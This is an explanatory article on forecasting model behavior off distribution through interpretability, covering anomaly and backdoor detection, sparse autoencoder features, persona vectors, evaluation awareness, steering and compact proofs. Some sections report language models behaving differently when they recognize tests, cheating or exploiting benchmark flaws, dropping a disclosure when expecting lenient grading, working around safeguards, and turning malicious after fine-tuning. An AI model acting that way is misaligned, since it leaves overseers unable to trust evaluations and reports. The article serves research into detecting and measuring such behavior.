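This is a reasonable defense of using correlations, but a correlation found in one group of models may not hold in another. A doctor who used hair color as a guide to prescribing painkillers would misjudge patients who dye their hair, and would need to know why the correlation exists to anticipate the mistake. Similarly, a developer who chose training methods by how often they produced hierarchical heads might select methods that produce the heads without the rule. The bracket experiments varied only a few settings of one small architecture, so they don't show how far the correlation extends.

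But causal findings have a similar limit, as Joshi and colleagues warn. An ablation's effect on some inputs may reveal little about its effect on others, as the correlation of 0.24 shows. Both kinds of evidence need testing beyond the sample that produced them, correlations on new kinds of models and ablations on new kinds of inputs.

### Markers of how well a model will transfer

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov et al., 2026) proposes looking for markers of generalization failure in neural networks, much as doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before anyone understood in detail how the body processes it. The paper studies image classifiers, where the activations just before the output form a cloud of points for each class of image. Two properties of these clouds were informative. The *effective dimension* is roughly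 the number of directions in which a cloud spreads out, with more weight on the points that matter for separating the classes. The *utility*, between 0 and 1, is low if the network has compressed its clouds more than it needs to.

Chou and colleagues trained many image classifiers that reached similar accuracy on the same ten classes. They then froze each network and trained a new output layer to recognize classes the network had never seen. Networks whose representations of the original images had lower dimension and utility usually did worse on the new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks had specialized in a few features that happened to be enough for the original task.

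They then applied the markers to 20 published architectures, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer set was always more accurate on ImageNet, the photographs used in training. For 14 architectures, both markers favored the same set, which was the older one in 13 cases. Across nine new collections of images, the favored weights did better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 percent. Across all 20 architectures, the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy did better only 37 percent of the time.

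That comparison makes the markers look better than they are. Someone who always chose the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67 percent, without measuring anything. On the two largest vision transformers, the markers were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

The markers don't work for every kind of shift. When Chou and colleagues tested classifiers on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images of the *original* classes, accuracy on clean images was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one. This supports the objection to relying on correlations alone. A marker that predicts how well a network adapts to new classes may be a poor predictor of how well it handles corrupted images, and without an explanation of why the marker works, researchers have to test it to find out.

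*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) tries to give such a ranking of models a firmer basis. It extracts a circuit for each class from the weights alone and scores how well the circuits keep their structure and stay distinct from one another. The paper proves that a model with perfect accuracy off distribution must have circuits that do both. The proof covers only that ideal case, so using the score to predict how other models will perform still relies on an observed correlation.

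### Flagging unusual processing

Counterfactual simulation requires researchers to know which algorithm the model uses. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to avoid this requirement. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, described the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in 2022. Its example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In training, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. On a new input, the model might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. ARC proposes finding an explanation of why the model predicts that the diamond will appear on training inputs, then checking whether that explanation also covers the new prediction. A computer could in principle do both, so no person would have to understand the explanation.

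The aim is to detect unusual processing rather than unusual inputs. ARC notes that a model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. This is the right distinction for off-distribution behavior, since a prompt that uses lira is harmless if the model makes the same comparisons as before. But in 2022 ARC had not settled on a definition of an explanation, and later experiments have mostly used statistical substitutes.

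Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They fitted detectors to the models' normal activations on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could identify the faulty reasoning among harder questions with new names, without flagging questions just for being harder. No detector worked well on every task and model. On addition, the best detectors had an AUC-ROC of 1.00 for both models. On judging the sentiment of a text, the average detector scored 0.49 for one model and 0.53 for the other, no better than guessing, and the best reached only about 0.75.

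More recently, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested a method that changes a model's weights instead of examining its activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how each one affects the model's error on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the same mechanism handles both, changes that damage it should raise both errors. If the errors vary independently, the model is probably using a different mechanism on the new input.

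Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and can activate with a trigger, such as a checkerboard pattern in the corner of a picture. On a standard benchmark for image classifiers, the method had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best. On language models, its AUC-ROC was consistently at least 0.98. A backdoor has to leave normal behavior intact, so it tends to depend on weight changes that hardly affect the model's outputs on trusted inputs. The same would be true of a dormant component that arose by accident. The researchers report that the method can also pick out off-distribution and adversarial images, but they describe this evidence as preliminary.

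These detectors are run-time checks, and a researcher can't tell from a warning what the model will do or whether its answer is wrong. An unfamiliar problem may call for an unusual but good solution.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, now under way, that requires something closer to an advance forecast. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a language model has solved correctly, and they use the model's internals to predict whether it would also solve altered versions, such as ones with different numbers. Guessing is right half the time. In the organizers' first trials, a probe on the last token of the problem was right 58 percent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69 percent of the time, with an uncertainty of several percentage points on each figure.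 Submissions closed in October 2026, and the competition's website lists a workshop for December 11.

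## Do these findings carry over to today's large language models?

Nobody has a complete mechanistic account of a large language model. Sharkey and colleagues list predicting how models will act in unseen situations among the main goals of mechanistic interpretability, and in 2025 they thought the field was still far from achieving most of them. Partial accounts have produced some correct predictions, such as the string that disrupted line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the run-time checks on Llama's answers, but these predictions involved narrow tasks that researchers had studied closely.

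Developers also want to predict broader behavior, such as whether a model will refuse dangerous requests in an untested language or behave as well with users as it did before release. To study such behavior, researchers look for a few directions in the model's activations that correlate with it, then measure or change the activations along those directions.

### Features depend on the text used to find them

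A common tool for finding such directions is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to describe another model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. For activations x at one layer, it computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Df + c

Here f contains the strength of each feature, the columns of D are the features' directions (each of length 1), and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make

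‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

small on average. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes strong or numerous features, so most features are zero on any given token. Researchers then look at the text that activates a feature most and give it a label such as "refusal".

The loss is averaged over a sample of text, so how often a feature occurs affects whether the autoencoder learns it. If an important direction occurs on only 1 token in 100,000, and leaving it out adds 25 to the squared error each time, the average loss rises by just 0.00025. A feature that reduces the error by only 0.01 on every tenth token lowers the average by 0.001, four times as much. If there is room for only one of them, training will favor the more frequent one.

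Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, found that the refusal direction can be missing in this way. Arditi and colleagues had earlier identified this single direction in chat models' activations, which largely controls whether the models refuse a request. Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the activations of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, as it processed web text. The autoencoder could not rebuild the refusal direction from a few interpretable features, and its most relevant feature was too coarse to control refusals as well as the direction did. When they trained a second autoencoder on conversations, it rebuilt the direction better and had better features for controlling refusals.

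The model's weights were the same for both autoencoders. Chat models routinely refuse requests, but web text contains few requests that call for refusal. As with the repeated names in GPT-2, the relevant inputs were missing from the researchers' sample, not from the model's training. Using conversations solved the problem here because Kissane and colleagues already knew which direction was missing.

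The list of features isn't unique even for a fixed sample. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders for the same layer can learn quite different features if their random starting weights differ. This is a problem for enumerative safety, since a feature missing from one list may appear in another.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes on raw activations, though they did better on some datasets. The study tested the idea that a probe using only features with a clear meaning should be less likely to pick up accidental cues, and so more likely to work after a shift. It compared the two kinds of probe on 113 classification datasets under four difficult conditions: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong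 labels, and a shift between training and test data.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) examined how well sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 show whether the model recognizes a question as answerable. Ordinary probes did better than these features on the kind of data the researchers had used to find the features. The features worked inconsistently on other kinds of data, so a good result on one dataset did not reliably predict a good result on another.

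A feature's relation to behavior can even reverse between languages. *Low resourced languages get jailbroken more*, a small study posted on an online forum, looked at a feature in Gemma 2 2B whose activation went along with more refusals in English but fewer in Japanese. The one-sided p-value for "more activation, more refusals" was 0.014 in English and 0.999 in Japanese, or about 0.001 for the opposite claim. The English result is weak because an autoencoder has thousands of features, and some will reach 0.014 by chance. Still, someone who labeled this the refusal feature after looking only at English would have predicted the wrong direction for Japanese.

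### Features of a bad persona

Brown and Young used small agents partly to study a problem that first appeared in large models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure, and the model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The fine-tuning data did not cover those questions, so this was a failure off distribution.

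In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment. They ran GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning it on several kinds of bad data, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that had become more active. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responded most, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the *toxic persona*. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations made such answers rarer.

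The OpenAI autoencoder learned its features from the base model, before any chat training, but still worked on the fine-tuned versions. Kissane and colleagues got worse results using web text, perhaps because such text contains many villains but few AI assistants that refuse requests.

The toxic persona feature gave some warning before behavior changed. When the team mixed a small share of incorrect answers into otherwise good training data, the feature became more active even though the model gave no misaligned answers on their main test. Misaligned answers appeared only with larger shares. But the team measured the feature while the fine-tuned models were processing the test prompts, so they were checking a model's general tendency at run time rather than predicting any answer in advance. They had also found the feature by studying models that were already misaligned, so it's unclear whether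 a team could find the right feature for a new kind of misbehavior before seeing an example of it.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) came closer to an advance forecast. For a trait such as malice, flattery or making things up, they averaged a model's activations over answers that showed the trait and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. This gave a direction v, which we can scale to length 1. Before fine-tuning the model on n examples, they calculated

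(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) · v

where aᵢ is the average activation on the i-th training answer and bᵢ is the average activation on the model's own answer to the same prompt. A high value means that the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers do. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this number was a good predictor of how strongly the trait would show after fine-tuning, including on questions unlike the training data.

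This forecast uses model internals and can be made before fine-tuning. But someone has to name the trait in advance, and the forecast covers only how strongly the trait shows on average.

### When the model can recognize a test

Developers test a model to predict what it will do after release. If the model can recognize when it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, then tests and real use are different distributions for it, even if they look alike to people. Signs of testing could then play the same role as the wall in CoinRun. If the model's good behavior always coincided with those signs, that behavior might disappear without them.

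Anthropic discusses this in its *system cards*, the long reports it publishes with new models. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations largely separated tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behavior so far. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

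To estimate how a model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, Anthropic's researchers have altered its activations during tests. In the simplest form of this technique, called *steering*, they find a direction v that represents "this is a test" and replace the activations h at some layer with

h − αv

where α sets the strength. If the model then behaves worse, its good behavior probably depended partly on awareness of the test.

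*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how they did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some of the directions were sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, which had become active more often during training. Others came from pairs of sentences that introduced a scenario as either fictional or real. Steering against these directions made the model mention tests less. The Transformer news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misaligned behavior also became more common in some cases, but that the steered model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

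Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. Steering the model to suppress this awareness made it cooperate with misuse more often, though still less often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Deception hardly changed. But Anthropic reported that steering raised deception more in Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, than in earlier models, so an estimate for one model may not apply to the next.

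### What steering cannot show

The direction v may represent more than awareness of a test. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 5 found cases where the model internally classified a request as an attempt at manipulation but didn't mention this in its output. If steering against "this is a test" also weakens suspicion of the user, the model will cooperate with misuse more often, even if it never behaved differently in tests.

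Steering may also leave some awareness in place. A language model that stops mentioning tests may still recognize them in a way the researchers haven't found, much as the CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws after the edit. Stronger steering could suppress more of this awareness, but it could also push the activations into states that no input would produce. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show whether any disturbance has a similar effect, but not whether the steered model behaves like one that doesn't suspect a test.

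Even if steering perfectly stopped a model from recognizing a test, a prompt that tempts it into blackmail would still be unusual. The result would show how an unsuspecting model responds to test prompts, which differ from the ones users send. That difference also makes it hard to check the estimate against real use. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use, it found Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, but we can't compare that figure directly with results from scenarios built to tempt the model.

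### Reading awareness without changing it

In its more recent cards, Anthropic has also used *natural language autoencoders*. These are two copies of the model, one that turns an activation into a written description and one that turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description may be misleading.

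Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an expense audit in which the model noticed that its total would count one receipt twice. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The description of its activations at that point included the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt didn't mention a grader. The final answer gave the double-counted total without the note. The model may have left out the note because it expected lenient grading, but this is an after-the-fact explanation of one answer, and nobody changed the activations to see whether the note would come back.

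A model that recognizes a test doesn't always behave well either. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, some descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. In other cases, it internally treated the situation as a test, never said so and behaved well. Anthropic selected these transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model, because its monitoring had flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

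The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a judge model scored each transcript from Anthropic's automated audit on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. (The 29 percent for Mythos Preview isn't comparable, because it also includes cases where awareness made no difference.)

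As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of which way awareness changed the behavior, or by how much. Knowing how often awareness affected the model's choices is not enough to work out how often it would misbehave without awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of audit transcripts and awareness affects its choices in 43 percent. If awareness prevented misbehavior in all of that 43 percent, the rate without awareness would be 45 percent. If awareness instead caused all the misbehavior, the rate would be zero.

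Changing the prompt is an easier way to measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, and in some runs added a line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For Fable 5.1, released about ten weeks earlier, the figures were 57 and 53 percent. These results come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

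If these results hold up, anyone who measured Fable 5.1 and expected its successor to respond similarly would have been badly wrong. The 34 percent may also underestimate what Fable 5.2 does when it doesn't suspect a test, since the model may sometimes have recognized the test even without the added line.

Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of peralice's environments with planted opportunities to cheat. But it did exploit unintended flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. A developer who had relied on results from the planted environments would have expected a more honest model.

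### How far does alignment training carry over?

Developers rely mainly on training to make good behavior hold in new situations, and changing the training data is much easier than reading a model's weights. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training data on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

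Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but didn't improve results on separate audits. The model may have learned how to respond to that kind of scenario and little else. That would be a familiar case of a correlation that holds in training but fails elsewhere. Training on examples that look nothing like the test makes it harder for the model to do well on the test that way.

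*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) is less encouraging overall. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found training that failed to carry over. Their successes are evidence that the choice of data matters, but they come from older models and a limited set of tests.

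Like Brown and Young's findings, these link training data to later behavior without describing a mechanism. An account of the mechanism could help explain what a score means, because training might have changed a general trait in one model and only the response to scenarios that look like the test in another, even if both score the same. Chen and colleagues' vectors could help distinguish these cases if researchers measured the trait on prompts that look nothing like the test.

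### A forecast that organizers can check

Predictions about real use are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for most of what users ask. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge avoids this difficulty by having entrants predict whether a model can also solve changed versions of a mathematics problem, since a computer can calculate the answers. A model counts as failing if it gets most of the changed versions wrong.

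Štefánik and colleagues produce the changed versions by turning each problem into a template. One template asks for a length in a triangle and leaves the three sides open, within limits such as BC being more than twice as long as AB. A short program calculates the correct answer for any permitted sides, so the organizers can generate as many versions as they need and see how often the model fails. They report that such changes can systematically mislead even frontier models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini Pro.

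The organizers planned to test at least eight of the best models from an earlier competition on 30 unpublished problems, for about 240 test cases. Someone guessing on 240 independent cases would usually score between 44 and 56 percent, but the real uncertainty is larger because eight cases share each problem. The organizers also leave out cases where the model doesn't solve the original reliably or where the changes have no consistent effect. A good score would therefore apply to clear cases, but a developer would also face many unclear ones.

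The competition paper predates the entries, so its only scores are from the organizers' first trials, which used one model with 8 billion parameters. The classifier based on confidence beat the probe in those trials, but the uncertainties were about 10 and 7.5 points, so it isn't clear that confidence was better. Neither method uses an account of how the model solves the problem.

A winning entry might not use one either. Entrants may draw on the model's behavior as well as its internals, and each submission can run for an hour per problem on eight GPUs. That could be enough time to make up similar problems and test how consistently the model handles them, which would not be mechanistic prediction. Entrants must submit short technical reports on their methods, which should show whether the best forecasts came from the internals.

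## What extra evidence would justify a prediction?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs reasons to trust a forecast before anyone can score it, unlike entrants in the AIMO challenge, who learn from the organizers whether their forecasts were right. A forecast based on an account of how the model handles training inputs depends on four assumptions: each part will behave as described outside its usual range, no dormant component will switch on, the same mechanism will handle the new inputs, and small errors in the account will stay small. Researchers can look for evidence on each assumption. For very small models, they can sometimes settle all four at once with a mathematical proof.

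### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, so a 40 gets about 3.4 times (e^1.24) as much attention as a 39 in the same list.

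There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers. Running a model on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is and requires no understanding of the mechanism. But each extra number in the list would multiply the work by at least 64, and four was the most the researchers could manage.

A *compact proof* gives a lower bound on accuracy with much less work. It combines a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overestimates accuracy, whatever the weights, with the result of that calculation for one model's weights. Knowledge of the mechanism tells researchers what the calculation can skip. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that a model gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. These contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original list. Fewer than 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of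 three such numbers need to be checked. The researchers assumed the most harmful possible value for any part whose contribution they didn't know, a method they call *pessimal ablation*.

They wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to all 151 models. The table shows four of them.

| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
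| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the mechanism to check only pairs | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| Check only pairs, without combining related effects | 34.9% | about 2 million |

More understanding made proofs shorter because it left fewer cases to check. It also made the bounds tighter, as the last two rows show. Suppose two parts of a model add to the right answer's lead. The first adds 0 and the second adds 10 when the last number in the list is small, and the reverse when it is large. The lead is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately guarantees only a lead of 0, as if the last number could be small and large at once. Researchers who know that both effects depend on the last number can add them together before taking the worst case.

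Some of the proofs treat the head's scores as if they depended only on the size of the number it reads from. The bound tended to be better for models where this was closer to true, even among proofs of the same length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations because the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

### Why the errors accumulate

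The bounds in the table fall quickly because no explanation covers everything in the weights. What remains looks like noise, and Gross and colleagues found no pattern in how the noise in one part combines with the noise in the next, so a proof has to assume the worst combination. The head's scores come from multiplying several matrices. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting proof guaranteed nothing useful. They call this *compounding structureless errors* and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel in practice.

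The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error after layer l by

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + eₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and eₗ is the new error from describing that layer imperfectly. If every layer can magnify a difference threefold and adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 295. The true error might still be close to 0.01, because most differences don't lie in the direction that a layer magnifies most.

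*Interactions between crosscoder features* also tries to remove the need to write each compact proof by hand. A *crosscoder* is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared list of features. The paper shows how to derive a proof from any crosscoder. The resulting bound is still too loose to guarantee anything about a whole model, but it is informative within a single MLP layer. Much of the error comes from treating each neuron as if it responded to only one feature. In a small model that writes stories, the strongest feature provided on average only 30 percent of a neuron's total input from features. Penalizing the other features during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60 percent and barely worsened its reconstructions.

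Researchers could also estimate what a network usually does instead of proving what it does in the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. The method needs less computation than sampling for the same precision. But the paper studies untrained networks with random weights, and an estimate doesn't come with a guarantee.

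### A guarantee needs a stated range

Gross and colleagues' bounds are averages over all lists of four numbers, with every list equally likely. Only 1,464 of these lists, less than 0.01 percent, consist of four consecutive numbers in any order, such as 21 to 24. A model could therefore fail on all of them and still satisfy a guarantee of 95.3 percent. The method works with other distributions, including ones the model never trained on, but someone has to choose the distribution before starting the proof. A proof about lists of four numbers also implies nothing about lists of five.

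The robustness condition in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* applies to every input in a region instead of to an average. To check it, the method joins the network and a candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and a verification program tries to prove that their outputs stay close enough throughout the region. The search removes a part from the circuit only if this proof still succeeds. A dormant component that switched on somewhere in the region and changed the output too much would make the proof fail, so the guarantee covers such components as well. (Certified Circuits, by contrast, guarantees only which parts the search selects.)

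On four small image models, circuits found by an ordinary search with sampled inputs met the condition in 9.5 to 46.5 percent of cases. Circuits found by the verified search always met it and were only slightly larger, but the verified search took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit on average, compared with less than a second for the ordinary one. A stricter test fixes the circuit's input and lets everything outside the circuit take any values that inputs in the region could produce. A search with this test took about 90 minutes for one of the models. Current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

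For text, researchers first need a way to describe a region. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) start from paraphrases. They replace words with synonyms or have a language model rephrase a sentence, then check which sparse autoencoder features remain among the 20 most active. With one of GPT-2's autoencoders, about 11 of the 20 remained after a one-word change, and about 5 remained after a full rephrasing. GPT-2 also changed its prediction for 21 percent of the one-word replacements, so the changes in features may partly reflect real changes in what the model does.

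Ladner and Althoff then prove limits on the autoencoder's error throughout a region that contains the activations from such paraphrases. Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90 percent. So far they can prove these limits only one layer at a time. A guarantee for the whole model would require showing that every output from one layer's region falls within the next layer's region, and for one GPT-2 layer the region was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff also warn that an autoencoder with a small error can still lack a feature that matters for safety. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) develop comparable guarantees for attention, for example that the positions a head attends to most stay the same throughout a small region.

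For PriceTag, a region of paraphrases might include a prompt that uses "price" instead of "cost". It wouldn't include prompts with forty items or prices in lira unless the researchers chose to add them.

### Finding the parts that could switch on

When a full proof isn't feasible, the weights can still show which parts of the network need closer study. In the two-unit network, the second unit receives x − 10. If x stays between 0 and 9, this value is between −10 and −1, so the unit stays off. If x can reach 15, the value can reach 5, and the unit can switch on. A computer can do this calculation for every unit in a larger network, layer by layer, and list the units that were idle in training but could become active on the new inputs. Any other unit that was idle in training will stay off throughout the stated range.

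This calculation takes little compute, but the ranges widen at every layer because each step allows for combinations of values that no real input produces. Ladner and Althoff note that such ranges often become too wide to be useful in language models. The list could then include nearly every unit.

Researchers can find out what a listed part does by forcing it to take a value outside its usual range. Gatmiry and colleagues did something like this to the first attention layer of their sorting models, which gives the second layer a rough upper limit. When they made the first layer divide its attention equally between two, three or four numbers, the second layer still tended toward the smallest of them. But when the first layer attended to a number very close to the current one, the second layer no longer stayed below that number. Longer lists contain such close numbers, so a rule about how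 two parts work together can hold over most of a range and fail in the cases that matter most for a forecast.

The calculated ranges show which values are worth forcing, since none of the new inputs could produce a value outside them.

Researchers who study a large language model usually have to run more varied text through it, and may miss parts that this text doesn't activate. No search is guaranteed to find everything. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed that a developer can in theory plant some kinds of behavior that nobody else could feasibly detect, even with all the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended this result to a class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

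### Matching the evidence to the claim

An account of PriceTag can be right about every part and still fail on lira if lira prices take another route through the network. Joshi and colleagues offer a way to work out what kind of evidence would address this. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates claims about what goes together, what changes what, and what would have happened in a particular case. Applied to PriceTag, it looks like this:

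| Kind of evidence | Example from dollar prompts | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe can tell from some activations whether the price is above the lower bound | The activations contain this information | Whether the model uses it |
| Intervention | Swapping those activations changes the model's answers | The activations affect answers to prompts like these | Whether there is another route, and whether the same holds for lira |
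| Counterfactual | On one prompt that the model got wrong, changing those activations would have corrected the answer | What would have corrected that answer | What would correct other answers |

Counterfactual claims are easier to test in neural networks than in medicine, because researchers can rerun a model on exactly the same prompt after changing part of it, while doctors can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. Researchers still have to specify what else they hold fixed, because other parts of the model may compensate for the change.

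Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence given for them. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. For example, "the circuit" suggests that there is only one. Joshi and colleagues treat these as potential gaps rather than errors, since words such as "encodes" have no agreed causal meaning.

None of the evidence in the table is enough by itself to show that a finding about dollars also holds for lira. Joshi and colleagues point to *transportability*, a branch of causal inference that studies when an effect measured under one set of conditions also holds under another. The answer depends on which steps of the process differ. If changing the currency changes only the step where the model reads a price, researchers need new evidence only about that step. They could give the model short sentences about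 lira prices, with no price range to compare them to, and check whether "16 lira" produces the same internal quantity as "16 dollars". They would have to run the model on some lira text, but not on the prompts whose answers they want to predict.

This makes the forecast depend on a narrower assumption, but researchers still need a reason to believe the currency affects nothing else. Joshi and colleagues list a similar problem as an open research question. When researchers edit a model's knowledge, they want to predict which prompts the edit will carry over to.

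### Retraining the model and studying its history

A finding about one model may be an accident of its random starting weights. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study how training produces a mechanism, not only the finished network. They point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at one point in training. One study that compared several model sizes and stages of training found that the general mechanism was consistent but the neurons involved changed considerably. An explanation that relies on particular neurons might therefore not apply to the next version of the model.

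Researchers can check how often a forecast holds by training the same kind of model many times. If a forecast based on a mechanism is correct for all of 100 retrained models, they can be 95 percent confident that it would fail for at most about 3 percent of further models from the same process. With 20 models, the limit is about 14 percent. Brown and Young's latent policy gradients rely on this kind of evidence, though without looking at any mechanism. The evidence applies only to models from the same process. In the sorting study, adding a second attention head per layer made the rule about single-stage models wrong.

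Retraining a small transformer 100 times takes little compute, but no developer can retrain its largest model that often. As a partial substitute, a team could compare saved copies from earlier stages of a single training run and list the parts that once affected the output but no longer do. Those parts would be good candidates for dormant components. The comparison might reveal something like the rule about opening brackets that Li and colleagues suspect was left over from early training. It wouldn't reveal a part that had never been active.

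Researchers can also intervene in training. Biderman and colleagues describe a study in which language models suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax and then improved sharply at grammar. The researchers changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it caused the improvement. This is stronger evidence of a link than finding both in the finished model.

Biderman and colleagues want explanations to predict behavior under controlled shifts, in which the supposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts no longer work. Moving the coin in CoinRun is one such shift. They also want researchers to state their predictions before running the experiment. In one of their examples, researchers predicted that a language model would be more likely to memorize text it saw late in training. The first experiments found no effect of training order, but later studies with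 better methods found one.

Biderman and colleagues present this as science working well, and it may be. But if a failed prediction always leads to a search for better methods, no result can count against the theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the physicist David Deutsch, prefer explanations that are *hard to vary*, meaning nobody can easily adjust them to fit an unwelcome result. Researchers can make such adjustments easier to notice by writing down, along with the prediction, what result would refute the explanation.

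### A forecast for one sorting model

Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting models are simple enough to show what a complete forecast could look like. Suppose a new transformer has learned to sort 16 different numbers between 1 and 256. Like theirs, it has two layers, one attention head per layer and no position embeddings. Nobody has run it on a longer list, and a team wants to forecast whether it will sort lists of 32, 64 and 128 numbers. The thresholds below are only examples.

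1. State the range. The forecast covers random lists of these three lengths, with no repeated numbers and no gap above 60 between neighboring numbers. The limit on gaps is there because every model in the study handled gaps up to some size and then failed abruptly. It excludes only about 3 in 1,000 random lists of 32 numbers and almost none of the longer ones.
2. Ablate the second attention layer and run the model on ordinary 16-number lists. If it still sorts more than 99 percent of them, it is single-stage, and the team forecasts failure on long lists. If it sorts fewer than 1 percent, it is two-stage, and the team continues. For anything in between, the team makes no forecast.
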